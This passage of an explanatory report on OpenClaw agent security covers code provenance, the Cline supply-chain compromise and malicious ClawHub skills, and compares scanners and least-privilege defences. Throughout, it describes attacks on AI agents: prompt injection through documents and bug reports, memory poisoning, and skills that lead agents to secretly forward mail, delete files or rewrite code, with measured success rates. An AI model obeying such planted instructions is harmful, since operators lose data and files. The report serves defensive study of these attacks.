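| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time because successes cluster. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, each of which was attempted 200 times.

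The same thing could happen with web pages. If one attack in a hundred always works on a certain model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent. For an agent that meets 200 different attacks, the formula correctly gives a risk of 87 per cent. If the agent instead meets one attack copied onto 200 pages, the risk is only 1 per cent, because an attack that fails on the first page will fail on the rest. The copied attack is worse for operators as a group, though, because when it works, it works on everyone who runs that model, perhaps on the same day.

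Other effects make the true risk higher than the formula gives. An attacker who has practised on a private copy of the agent will publish the version that worked, and its success rate may be far above the benchmark average. Attackers can also learn from failures, so their later pages may be more dangerous. And a page that does no direct damage may still leave a line in MEMORY.md, such as a claim that the operator trusts a certain website. The agent then reads every later page with that line in its prompt, so a success rate measured on a fresh agent no longer applies.

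## Provenance of the agent's own code

Prompt injection works even on an agent whose code does exactly what its developers intended. An operator also has to know whether the code itself is sound. Part of the answer is its provenance, the verifiable record of who made a piece of software, from what source, and how it reached the user. "Can I trust this code?" is really four questions:

- Identity: who published it?
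- Integrity: is this copy the version they published?
- Review: has anyone competent examined it?
- Behaviour: what does it do when it runs?

A valid signature on an agent's code is little evidence that the developer is honest or that the code is safe. A criminal can sign malware with a valid key, and an honest developer can publish a program that deletes the wrong folder.

### What signatures and build records establish

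Software signing relies on a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing even one character changes the hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed this exact file. The check can't show that the holder is honest or that nobody has stolen the key.

An operator can also pin a package, which means recording its version and hash and having the installer reject anything else. Pinning prevents the package from being replaced without the operator's knowledge, but it also blocks fixes. Anyone who had pinned an early February version of OpenClaw would have kept the ClawJacked flaw until they changed the pin.

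Most people install a finished package instead of building the program from its source code. OpenClaw's developers write in TypeScript, and a build step converts it into the JavaScript that runs. Someone who tampers with that step can produce a malicious program from clean source. If a build is reproducible, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so outsiders can check a package by rebuilding it and comparing the files. A build attestation is a signed statement from the build service that links a file's hash to a particular version of the source code and to the automated job that built the file. Users can check the attestation without rebuilding the program, but they have to trust the build service.

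| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved this exact file | Whether the holder is honest and still controls the key |
| Pinned version and hash | This is the same file as before | Whether the earlier file was sound |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the public source | Whether the source or the build tools are malicious |
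| Build attestation | Which source and which job produced the file | Whether someone interfered with the job |

In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in the compression library XZ Utils after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the library for about two years and become one of its maintainers, then released two versions with the back door and signed them with the expected key. Part of the back door was in the release files but missing from the public code repository, so people who read only the repository could not have seen all of it.

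### Thompson's compiler

Even a complete reading of the source code can miss a backdoor, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He imagined an attacker who alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both tricks to that copy. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code and recompile, and every compiler built with the altered one will still have them.

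Rebuilding the login program wouldn't reveal the problem if everyone used the altered compiler, because they would all get the same bad file. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for altered compilers. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile that source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been altered and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly.

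OpenClaw also depends on a JavaScript runtime, build tools and an operating system that its operator will never check in this way. It relies on a language model too, which Thompson didn't have to consider. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like source code. Someone who reads all of OpenClaw's code can find out which checks a tool call must pass, but not which tool calls the model will make.

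### The Cline release that installed OpenClaw

In February 2026, a compromised release of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), someone used a stolen publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program early on 17 February on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. The release added an instruction to install the latest OpenClaw, but the program file was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version's. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected.

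The underlying flaw was that Cline had given an AI agent shell access and the job of sorting incoming bug reports, which anyone could write. This exposed the credentials for publishing new versions to theft by prompt injection. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. The team then deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

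Rizwan says nobody received malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. OSV labels the package malicious in its database entry on the same release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). Plate (2026) calls the release compromised in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. All three describe the same unauthorised installation, so their disagreement is about the word "malicious". The practical harm was probably small, since a newly installed OpenClaw does little until someone connects it to a model.

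This copy of OpenClaw was genuine, so checking its identity and integrity would have found nothing wrong. The unauthorised release was Cline 2.3.0, which the attacker published from the real Cline account. Since version 2.4.0, Cline's releases have carried build attestations, and the project no longer keeps long-lived publishing tokens for npm. If Cline had already used attestations in February, an installer that required one would have rejected 2.3.0, because the attacker published it outside the normal build job. Attestations would not have stopped an attacker who got inside the build job, which the original flaw also made possible, because the job would have produced a genuine attestation for a bad file. Cline therefore also stopped its publishing jobs from using storage shared with other jobs.

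### Old names and a fake utility

OpenClaw is the project's fifth name, which makes it harder for a newcomer to identify the real publisher. A guide from January may tell readers to install Clawdbot, and an impostor who controls an abandoned name, or a similar one, can exploit readers who follow it. The name changes also scatter the security record. The independent tracker cnb.cool (2026) lists "clawdbot", "moltbot" and "clawhub" as terms people need to search for in addition to "openclaw".

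OpenClaw's own code had a similar flaw in how it handled names. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes 13 security advisories (reports of flaws) in which the agent recognised permitted senders by a name they could change. On Telegram, for example, if a trusted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next could command the agent. The developers now require Telegram's permanent numeric ID.

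The same paper documents a fake installer. A skill on ClawHub, supposedly for financial data, came with instructions to first install a utility with the official-sounding name "openclawcli". The Windows download came from an unrelated GitHub account, and the Mac instructions displayed a plausible web address but fetched a script from somewhere else. Both installed the attacker's software. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so the download's location there did not show that it was official.

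A signature would have helped only a user who knew whose signature to expect. The skill was also designed to make the agent pass on the installation instructions, so the request seemed to come from software the user already trusted. An operator can avoid this attack by getting OpenClaw and its components only through links on the project's own site, whatever the agent recommends.

### Dependencies, releases and AI-written contributions

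A JavaScript program normally uses packages by other people, which in turn use more packages. Each package in this dependency tree has its own publisher, whose account an attacker might take over. OpenClaw's maintainers have reviewed their dependencies and removed some from the core program, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. They have also moved features into plugins. Operators who don't need those features therefore have fewer dependencies, but installing a plugin also installs its dependencies.

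The code also changes very quickly. GitHub counted more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes) by 26 August 2026, or 250 to 300 a day since the project began. No outsider can review code at that rate. Steinberger used to make every release alone. In OpenClaw's post on security, he says he now shares the work with another employee of the foundation, and each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off, which is a person's approval, not a cryptographic signature.

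AI tools write many of the proposed changes, which Steinberger calls "prompt requests". Some contributors submitted hundreds at once from what one maintainer called automated "software factories". Steinberger cares less about whether a person wrote the code than about whether the contributor thought the feature through. The maintainers value transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent, along with screenshots that show testing.

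The maintainers also use AI tools to review the proposals. This lets them cover more code, but a reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, especially if both are wrong about what the program is supposed to protect. A contributor's record is not a reliable substitute for review either. Some people copied others' proposals to collect the badges the project awarded for accepted work. The XZ Utils attacker gained trust with real contributions, which are harder to recognise as part of an attack.

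### Code that exists for a few seconds

In the invoice example, the agent wrote a short script to build the spreadsheet and ran it immediately. That script has no publisher and no official version to compare it with, and nobody reviewed it unless the operator did. An operator could verify every file in OpenClaw and still run new, unreviewed code in the first minute of use.

The script also depends on everything the model has read. A hostile PDF in the model's input could have influenced it, and no signature on OpenClaw covers that input. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore propose labelling every piece of text in the input with its origin and using the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. OpenClaw now partly does the labelling. It records the origin of messages sent from one agent session to another, which it used to store as though a user had typed them.

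Labels could identify a PDF as written by a stranger, but they wouldn't show what the agent's script does. A developer can test a fixed program in an isolated environment before releasing it, but an agent may write a different script the next time it receives the same request. The remaining protection is to limit what any script can access while it runs.

### What 1,309 reports measure

OpenClaw's advisory record is the best public evidence about review of its code. Steinberger's post gives these totals for 10 January to 30 April 2026:

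| | All advisories | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) |

The maintainers had neither published the remaining 28 advisories nor closed them as invalid. Steinberger says many of the invalid reports were about the agent running commands, which is its purpose. But the project judges reports against its own trust model, so the number of valid flaws depends partly on what it promises to protect. If a model follows malicious instructions in an invoice and uses only the tools it is allowed to use, the project may not count this as a flaw, even though the operator loses files.

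Outside researchers also found many weak reports. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 security-labelled issues in OpenClaw's public repository and judged that 180 described a concrete concern. They didn't test whether the 180 were exploitable.

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of the system each one affects. They started with 190 from February and extended the set to 470 by 15 April.

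| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21%) | 121 (26%) |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18%) | 119 (25%) |
| Rules about which commands may run | 46 (24%) | 77 (16%) |
| Passing tool calls to tools | 40 (21%) | 69 (15%) |
| Container (sandbox) boundary | 17 (9%) | 39 (8%) |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 7 (4%) | 28 (6%) |
| Text given to the model | 5 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
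| Other | 0 | 6 (1%) |

The paper argues that many of these flaws arose because the developers wrote each part as if its input came from a trusted source, and each part made its own security decisions. They repeated the sender-name mistake across messaging services because they had no shared code for checking identity. The lack of central checks also let an attacker combine separate flaws. Three flaws that the developers had individually rated moderate or high, not critical, together gave an attacker full control of the host.

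The table is weaker evidence about which part is most dangerous. The command rules had the most advisories in February and ranked third in April, partly, perhaps, because researchers started looking elsewhere. Attention also seems to affect the total number of advisories, since the filing rate rose and fell faster than OpenClaw's code could have got worse and recovered. People filed about four advisories a day up to 16 February, over 12 a day for the rest of the month, and about five a day from March to mid-April.

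If a program has *N* flaws and reviewers find each one with probability *p*, they will find *Np* flaws on average. Forty discoveries could come from 50 flaws and a thorough search (*p* = 0.8), or from 4,000 flaws and a superficial one (*p* = 0.01). A single active reviewer can noticeably raise the number of flaws found. At one point early in the year, the security firm AISLE claimed credit for roughly one in five of all OpenClaw advisories.

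The overlap between reviewers' findings is a better clue to the total number of flaws. Suppose two teams search independently, and one finds 30 flaws and the other finds 24, with six in common. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so its 24 are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be around 120. Real teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low. OpenClaw's published totals don't include the overlap.

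Totals from different databases aren't comparable either. On 11 March, cnb.cool listed 11 OpenClaw flaws with full records in CVE, the standard public catalogue, while Suwansathit and colleagues count 223 advisories by the end of February. Corgea, a security company, marks some entries in its list as duplicates. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that uses OpenClaw as an example, reports that security companies' totals vary with their counting rules.

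### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit is usually better evidence than a stream of reports, because someone chooses what to examine and checks the findings. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026. The available figures come from OpenClaw's own summary, relayed by ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated news item from September. They are therefore less certain than figures from a report by the auditors would be. The summary lists 24 confirmed flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all the flaws that required action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter a long-term support release.

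Some flaws arose because OpenClaw failed to carry permissions through a request with several steps. In other cases, it checked one resource and then acted on another. The auditors also flagged long-running tasks, which should lose access as soon as the operator revokes it.

The result is moderately encouraging because specialists with AI tools found no critical flaws, though they did find 24 less serious ones that had survived months of public scrutiny. Version 2026.8.1 was also OpenClaw 2.0, the project's largest update, so operators who installed it for the repairs also got a lot of new code.

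The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. OpenAI also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, so the audit wasn't fully independent of the project's backers. The publication of 24 flaws is some evidence against a whitewash. Limited time may be a bigger concern, since Trail of Bits offers each selected project one engineer for one week.

Other projects in the programme show how quickly the number of known flaws can rise when specialists start looking. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. The firm's website quotes one maintainer whose project had been audited the year before and had received countless AI-generated reports. The programme still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. The firm chose which comments to publish, so this case may not be typical.

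### Whether open source is safer

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because its code is open. Openness did make some of the review possible. Suwansathit and colleagues could compare the code before and after each fix, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed product. Anyone can also check whether a fix addresses the cause or only one way of exploiting it.

But public code doesn't guarantee that a competent person will read it or that the developers will respond. One of OpenClaw's public tests for Telegram confirmed that the agent accepted senders by username, which users can change. The developers treated this as a feature until someone recognised the danger. Public code helped a researcher find the flaw in Cline, but his private report went unanswered for 39 days. Attackers can read the code too, and a published fix shows them the flaw in every copy that hasn't been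 updated.

A proper test of the claim would compare an open agent with a closed one that has similar powers and has received similar scrutiny, but no such comparison exists. A company can fix flaws in a closed agent without announcing them. If it publishes only ten advisories, users can't tell whether the agent has few flaws, few people have looked for them, or the company has kept the rest private.

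## Third-party skills and plugins

Operators can extend OpenClaw with plugins and skills written by other people. A plugin, such as the one that handles telephone calls, is a program that runs inside the gateway. A skill, such as the mail-search skill in the invoice example, consists mainly of written instructions, so checking its code is not enough to establish that it is safe.

### What a skill contains

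A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Scripts are optional. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in only 11.5 per cent of the 31,132 skills it analysed. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found them in 44.1 per cent of skills on ClawHub.

Installing a skill puts this folder where the agent looks for skills, and the model can then open it whenever a request seems to match. The operator normally approves the skill only once. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the skill can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt. The operator in the invoice example approved the mail skill weeks earlier and may never have opened SKILL.md.

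### Harm without a harmful program

An agent follows the written instructions in a skill, so a skill can do damage without containing any harmful program. A dishonest mail skill could tell the agent to send a copy of every message to an "archive" address, and the agent would do so with the mail login its operator gave it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a real skill named "email" that secretly copied all messages to an attacker.

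A malicious skill also has an advantage over a prompt injection in a PDF. Developers train models to distrust instructions in documents, but an operator installs a skill so that the agent will follow the instructions in it. The same instruction, such as uploading the results somewhere, may be legitimate in a skill that publishes reports but theft in one that adds up invoices.

Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the skills they confirmed as malicious, with 84.2 per cent in SKILL.md and 8.5 per cent in scripts or other code. Many attacks still involved malware. The most common technique was to download a program from elsewhere and run it, which keeps the malware out of the folder that a scanner inspects.

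### What a phone app has to declare

A phone app must declare in advance that it wants to use features such as the camera or the contact list. An app that hasn't declared the microphone, for example, can't record audio. The phone also prompts its owner to allow or refuse sensitive permissions, and blocks the ones the owner refuses.

A skill can list permissions too, but Li, Wu and colleagues note that the specification for skills doesn't require the agent to enforce them. The list may also be too broad to help. A sample skill in *Agent Skills in the Wild* lists permissions to read files and run shell commands, and the shell permission covers nearly everything the account can do.

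Extensions for language models used to face stricter requirements. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had to declare every operation they offered, ran on their makers' servers and went through a review before listing. Few developers wrote them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills are far easier to write because they use prose instead of a formal declaration. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that this also makes a sandbox harder to assess, because nobody can check whether it gives a skill more access than it needs if the skill never had to state its needs.

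### Vulnerable, malicious or only flagged

A vulnerable skill contains a weakness, usually by mistake, such as an access key stored in a readable file. A malicious skill is meant to cause harm. A flagged skill is one that a scanner marked as suspicious, and it may be neither vulnerable nor malicious. News reports often mix up these three groups, although their sizes differ enormously.

The best-known figure, 26.1 per cent, refers mostly to vulnerable skills. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, but not from ClawHub. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. The figure is 8,126 of those 31,132, although later papers sometimes apply it to all 42,447.

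A pattern matcher and a set of filters picked out candidate skills, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each one. To test this automated method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The method found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills, a recall of 82.5 per cent. It wrongly flagged eight others, so its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 86.7 per cent. Allowing for errors, the researchers estimated that the true share of vulnerable skills was between 23 and 30 per cent.

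Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as installing a package without specifying an exact version. Skills with high-severity patterns, which the paper treats as likely signs of malice, made up 5.2 per cent of the total. But such patterns are weak evidence of intent. When the researchers manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

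### The 341 malicious skills on ClawHub

*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a report by the security company Koi with an OpenClaw bot as narrator, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February. The audit found 341 malicious skills, or 11.9 per cent, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked each of them. Koi gives no error rate, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it offers its own scanner.

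Koi attributes 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it calls ClawHavoc. Like the skill with the fake "openclawcli" utility, these came with instructions to install an extra tool first, and that tool stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which kept antivirus programs from scanning its contents. The campaign published many near-copies of each skill, including 111 for cryptocurrency users and 29 with names similar to ClawHub's.

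The other six used different methods. Two appeared to work properly as search tools for a betting site, but a back door in the middle of their code opened whenever the agent ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation instructions would have missed it.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites a higher early estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed.

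### Later counts

To find malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from the same two catalogues as the vulnerability study, which had the same lead author. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with fake passwords and keys, then reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, and the catalogues later removed all 157.

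This method produces few false positives, with a precision of 99.6 per cent on a labelled test set. But it misses attacks that take longer than 60 seconds, the limit for each run. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that had not been confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9 per cent were real attacks that needed several sessions. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 78 more malicious skills. Another 93.2 per cent of the rechecked skills contained code with triggers that the test never set off, so the paper treats its count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound.

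*MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven catalogues as malicious. Manual review confirmed 400 of them, so over a third of the flags were wrong. Of the confirmed skills, 262 came from three catalogues whose operators claim to have security checks.

The largest count for ClawHub itself comes from the project and the chip maker NVIDIA. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) lists the marketplace's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, made these verdicts using the results of three scanners and other information about each skill.

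| Count | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two catalogues | Vulnerable or malicious, according to software | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Koi, early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious, checked by a person | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 (under 8%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two catalogues | Malicious, observed in operation and checked by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
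| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven catalogues | Malicious, checked by hand | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Malicious, according to a language model | 206 (0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues | The same 67,453 | Suspicious, according to a language model | 25,504 (37.8%) |

### Why the percentages differ

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend most on the definition used. Yi Liu's two studies drew on the same catalogues a month apart, but one reported risky patterns in 26.1 per cent of skills, while the other reported observed attacks in 0.16 per cent.

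Large campaigns account for much of the rest. All but six of the 341 malicious skills Koi found came from ClawHavoc, and without that campaign the rate would be 0.2 per cent of the marketplace. A single attacker published 54.1 per cent of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found the fake-prerequisite trick in 86.3 per cent of them. One attacker can therefore multiply the rate in a week, and the marketplace can lower it just as fast by deleting the copies.

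Reports also differ in how they count copies. *Technical Report* (2026), from the security company Snyk, lists 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand, counting each republished copy separately. The researchers hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged, so they warn against treating 76 as the total.

Timing also affects the results, because a survey can only find skills that are still listed. Malicious skills were probably overrepresented among the 7,353 that vanished before Liu, Wang and colleagues could analyse them. Koi surveyed ClawHub during an attack, while the May figures came after months of removals.

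An operator's chance of installing something harmful depends on which skills they choose, so none of these percentages measures it. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it. The campaign would barely affect a count of listings.

### ClawHub's scanners and their false alarms

ClawHub checks skills with three scanners before it lists them. VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in the code and text. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, assesses the skill's instructions and the permissions it claims. Koc and colleagues found that these scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

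The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills whose final verdict was malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14, but SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills judged suspicious. These figures don't prove that SkillSpector misses malicious instructions, because the final verdict came from a model that had seen the scanners' results and may have reserved "malicious" for skills with recognisable malware. The 206 may also exclude malicious skills that fooled all three scanners.

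Many of ClawHub's automated "suspicious" flags are wrong. In its spring post on security, OpenClaw said its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged. False alarms therefore took up much of the moderators' time, but the figures don't give an error rate, because some authors may not notice the flag or bother to appeal.

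A common cause of false positives in security scans is that legitimate skills can behave like malicious ones. For example, a weather skill may read its own access key and send it to the weather service, which a simple rule would flag as credential theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a collection of skills for researchers, identifies this as a systematic false positive. The maintainers' scan of 163 skills produced 988 findings, which they decline to present as a count of vulnerabilities.

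Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether context could clear up such cases. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 3.8 and 41.9 per cent of skills, depending on the scanner and marketplace. The researchers used a language model to compare 2,887 skills, all flagged by both of the team's own scanners, with the projects they came from. Only 15, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. That is a share of flagged skills rather than of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub because skills there lack the necessary project files. An attacker could also get past this check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill.

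Malicious skills are rare, so most of the skills a scanner flags may be harmless. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test in which Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The false-positive rate must be lower on ClawHub, where Holzbauer's team found that the scanner flagged about 17 per cent of all skills. Suppose it flags 17 per cent of harmless skills and 91 per cent of malicious ones, and that 300 skills in 100,000 are malicious. It would then flag 273 malicious skills and about 16,950 harmless ones, so only one in 63 flagged skills would be malicious. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would lose about a sixth of its catalogue, and if it only showed warnings, users would soon learn to ignore them.

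Scanners can also miss deliberate attacks. Trail of Bits found that attackers could evade Cisco's scanner and those on ClawHub and skills.sh. Scanning skills before listing them is still worthwhile because it catches mass-produced malware with little effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### Publishers, updates and declared permissions

ClawHub requires publishers to log in through GitHub. This lets moderators remove everything a bad account has published, but anyone can open another account. Snyk saw attackers republish the same skill under new names, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes campaigns in which apparently independent authors used the same servers. ClawHub also plans to sign skills but had not started by the end of May.

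An attacker can also take over the address from which an honest publisher's skill is downloaded. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub for many of their skills, and if a publisher changes their GitHub account name, someone else may be able to claim the old one. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way, one of which had 2,032 downloads, and reserved the account names to keep attackers from claiming them. ClawHub avoids most of this risk by storing and distributing the files itself.

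Storing the files also lets a marketplace rescan every update before users receive it. Without rescanning, an attacker could publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then add the harmful part. Liu, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in vulnerability between skills updated in the previous 90 days and older ones, so a recent update is not a sign of safety. Rescanning can miss changes when a skill tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website, because the website's owner can change those instructions without publishing a new version of the skill. Koc and colleagues mention a similar weakness in Amazon's Alexa, where developers could alter a voice skill on their own servers after it had passed review.

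Declared permissions would help most if the agent's software enforced them. If the mail-search skill had declared only that it reads mail, the software could have blocked the secret copies. But a skill for answering mail has to send messages, and its author could abuse that permission. Enforcement is also harder than on a phone, where each app is a separate program. Instructions from several skills can end up in the same prompt, and when the model tries to send a message, the software may be unable to determine which skill's instructions led to it.

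### Skills that turn harmful when they run

Some attacks only become visible when the agent uses the skill. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang et al., 2027) gives the example of a skill that has the agent retrieve an installation script and run it later, where each step looks reasonable by itself. The paper's system runs skills in a controlled environment and checks every action the agent requests. On 168 test items, it identified all the tampered skills without a false alarm. Using its findings to repair skills worked less well. With GPT-5.5, repairs reduced the number of successful attacks from 60 to 30 out of 155 cases.

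*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills whose code is harmless when they are published. The skills' written instructions lead the agent to rewrite the code during use, so a scanner that checks only the code before installation won't detect the attack. The researchers took 300 real skills with Python code and tried to add 12 kinds of harmful behaviour to each. To save money, they tested the commercial models on only 50 of the skills. They counted an attack as successful if the rewritten code did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the average success rate and the rates for two of the 12 behaviours.

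| Model | Average of all 12 | Deleting local files | Sending data to a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41.6% | 47.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.8% | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Qwen model was more vulnerable than the smaller one, perhaps because it was better at following complicated instructions. Sonnet never added code that sent data to a remote server, but it added code that deleted files almost half the time. Sonnet ran in Claude Code, while the other models ran in OpenHands, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers didn't test OpenClaw.

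Chen and colleagues tried two prompt-injection detectors on the skills' written instructions, but the detectors either missed many of the attacks or flagged too many harmless skills. Telling the agent never to modify a skill didn't work reliably either.

The study's own defence makes the skill's folder read-only, so the operating system's kernel blocks any attempt to change the code while the agent is using it. This cut the attack's success rate to zero and caused little disruption, since the harmless skills in the study never needed to change their own code.

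The defence only stops changes to the skill's own files. An attacker could still have the agent write a new script in another folder, unless another rule prevents it. The deceptive mail skill would also work, because it doesn't rely on changing any code.

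## Least privilege and approval of actions

An agent with a read-only mail login couldn't forward anything, so the dishonest mail skill would fail however its instructions were worded. This applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined in 1975: every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Least privilege limits damage whatever the cause. A read-only login prevents a deletion whether the agent has lost an instruction, as in Summer Yue's case, or is following one in a hostile PDF. Saltzer and Schroeder pair least privilege with "fail-safe defaults": starting with no access and adding permissions, rather than starting with full access and adding prohibitions. The user soon notices a forgotten permission because the program can't do its job, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until the program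 does harm.

### Anderson's three conditions

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written on behalf of a panel advising the US Air Force, described how to enforce limits on access. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that some of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor uses a table that lists the operations each user or program may perform on each file or device.

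The check has to meet three conditions:

- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell's large computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but that check was off while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. The panel didn't accept failed break-ins as a substitute for analysis, because it held that a system's security is still unknown when a team of friendly attackers can't get in.

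A rule in an agent's prompt, such as "never delete mail until I confirm", meets none of the conditions. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule before each tool call, and compaction may have removed it from the prompt. The rule shares the model's input with emails from strangers, any of which may contradict it. The rule is short, but whether the agent follows it depends on a computation over billions of weights that nobody can analyse completely.

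Li and colleagues graded 11 kinds of defence against the same conditions. Prompt rules and spotlighting failed all three. Training a model to prefer the operator's instructions partly met the condition that a defence must run on every access, and failed the other two. All seven defences outside the model met the first two conditions, but only three, including a sandbox on the host, fully met the third. The sandbox's grade on the third condition is generous by Anderson's standard, because Li and colleagues asked only whether someone could check the policy in advance, and the Linux kernel, which enforces many sandboxes, has tens of millions of lines of code.

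*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, Nanobot, the security-focused IronClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment. All four controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may be able to interfere with the file checks too. The researchers also found that running these agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, so choosing a product described as secure isn't enough.

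### A permission set for the March invoices

The invoice task is a convenient test of least privilege because an operator can list its needs in advance.

| Need | What the agent gets | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | Read-only access to messages from February to April that contain "invoice" | All other mail; deleting, moving and sending |
| Save the attachments and the result | One new folder | The Documents folder, the agent's memory and its settings |
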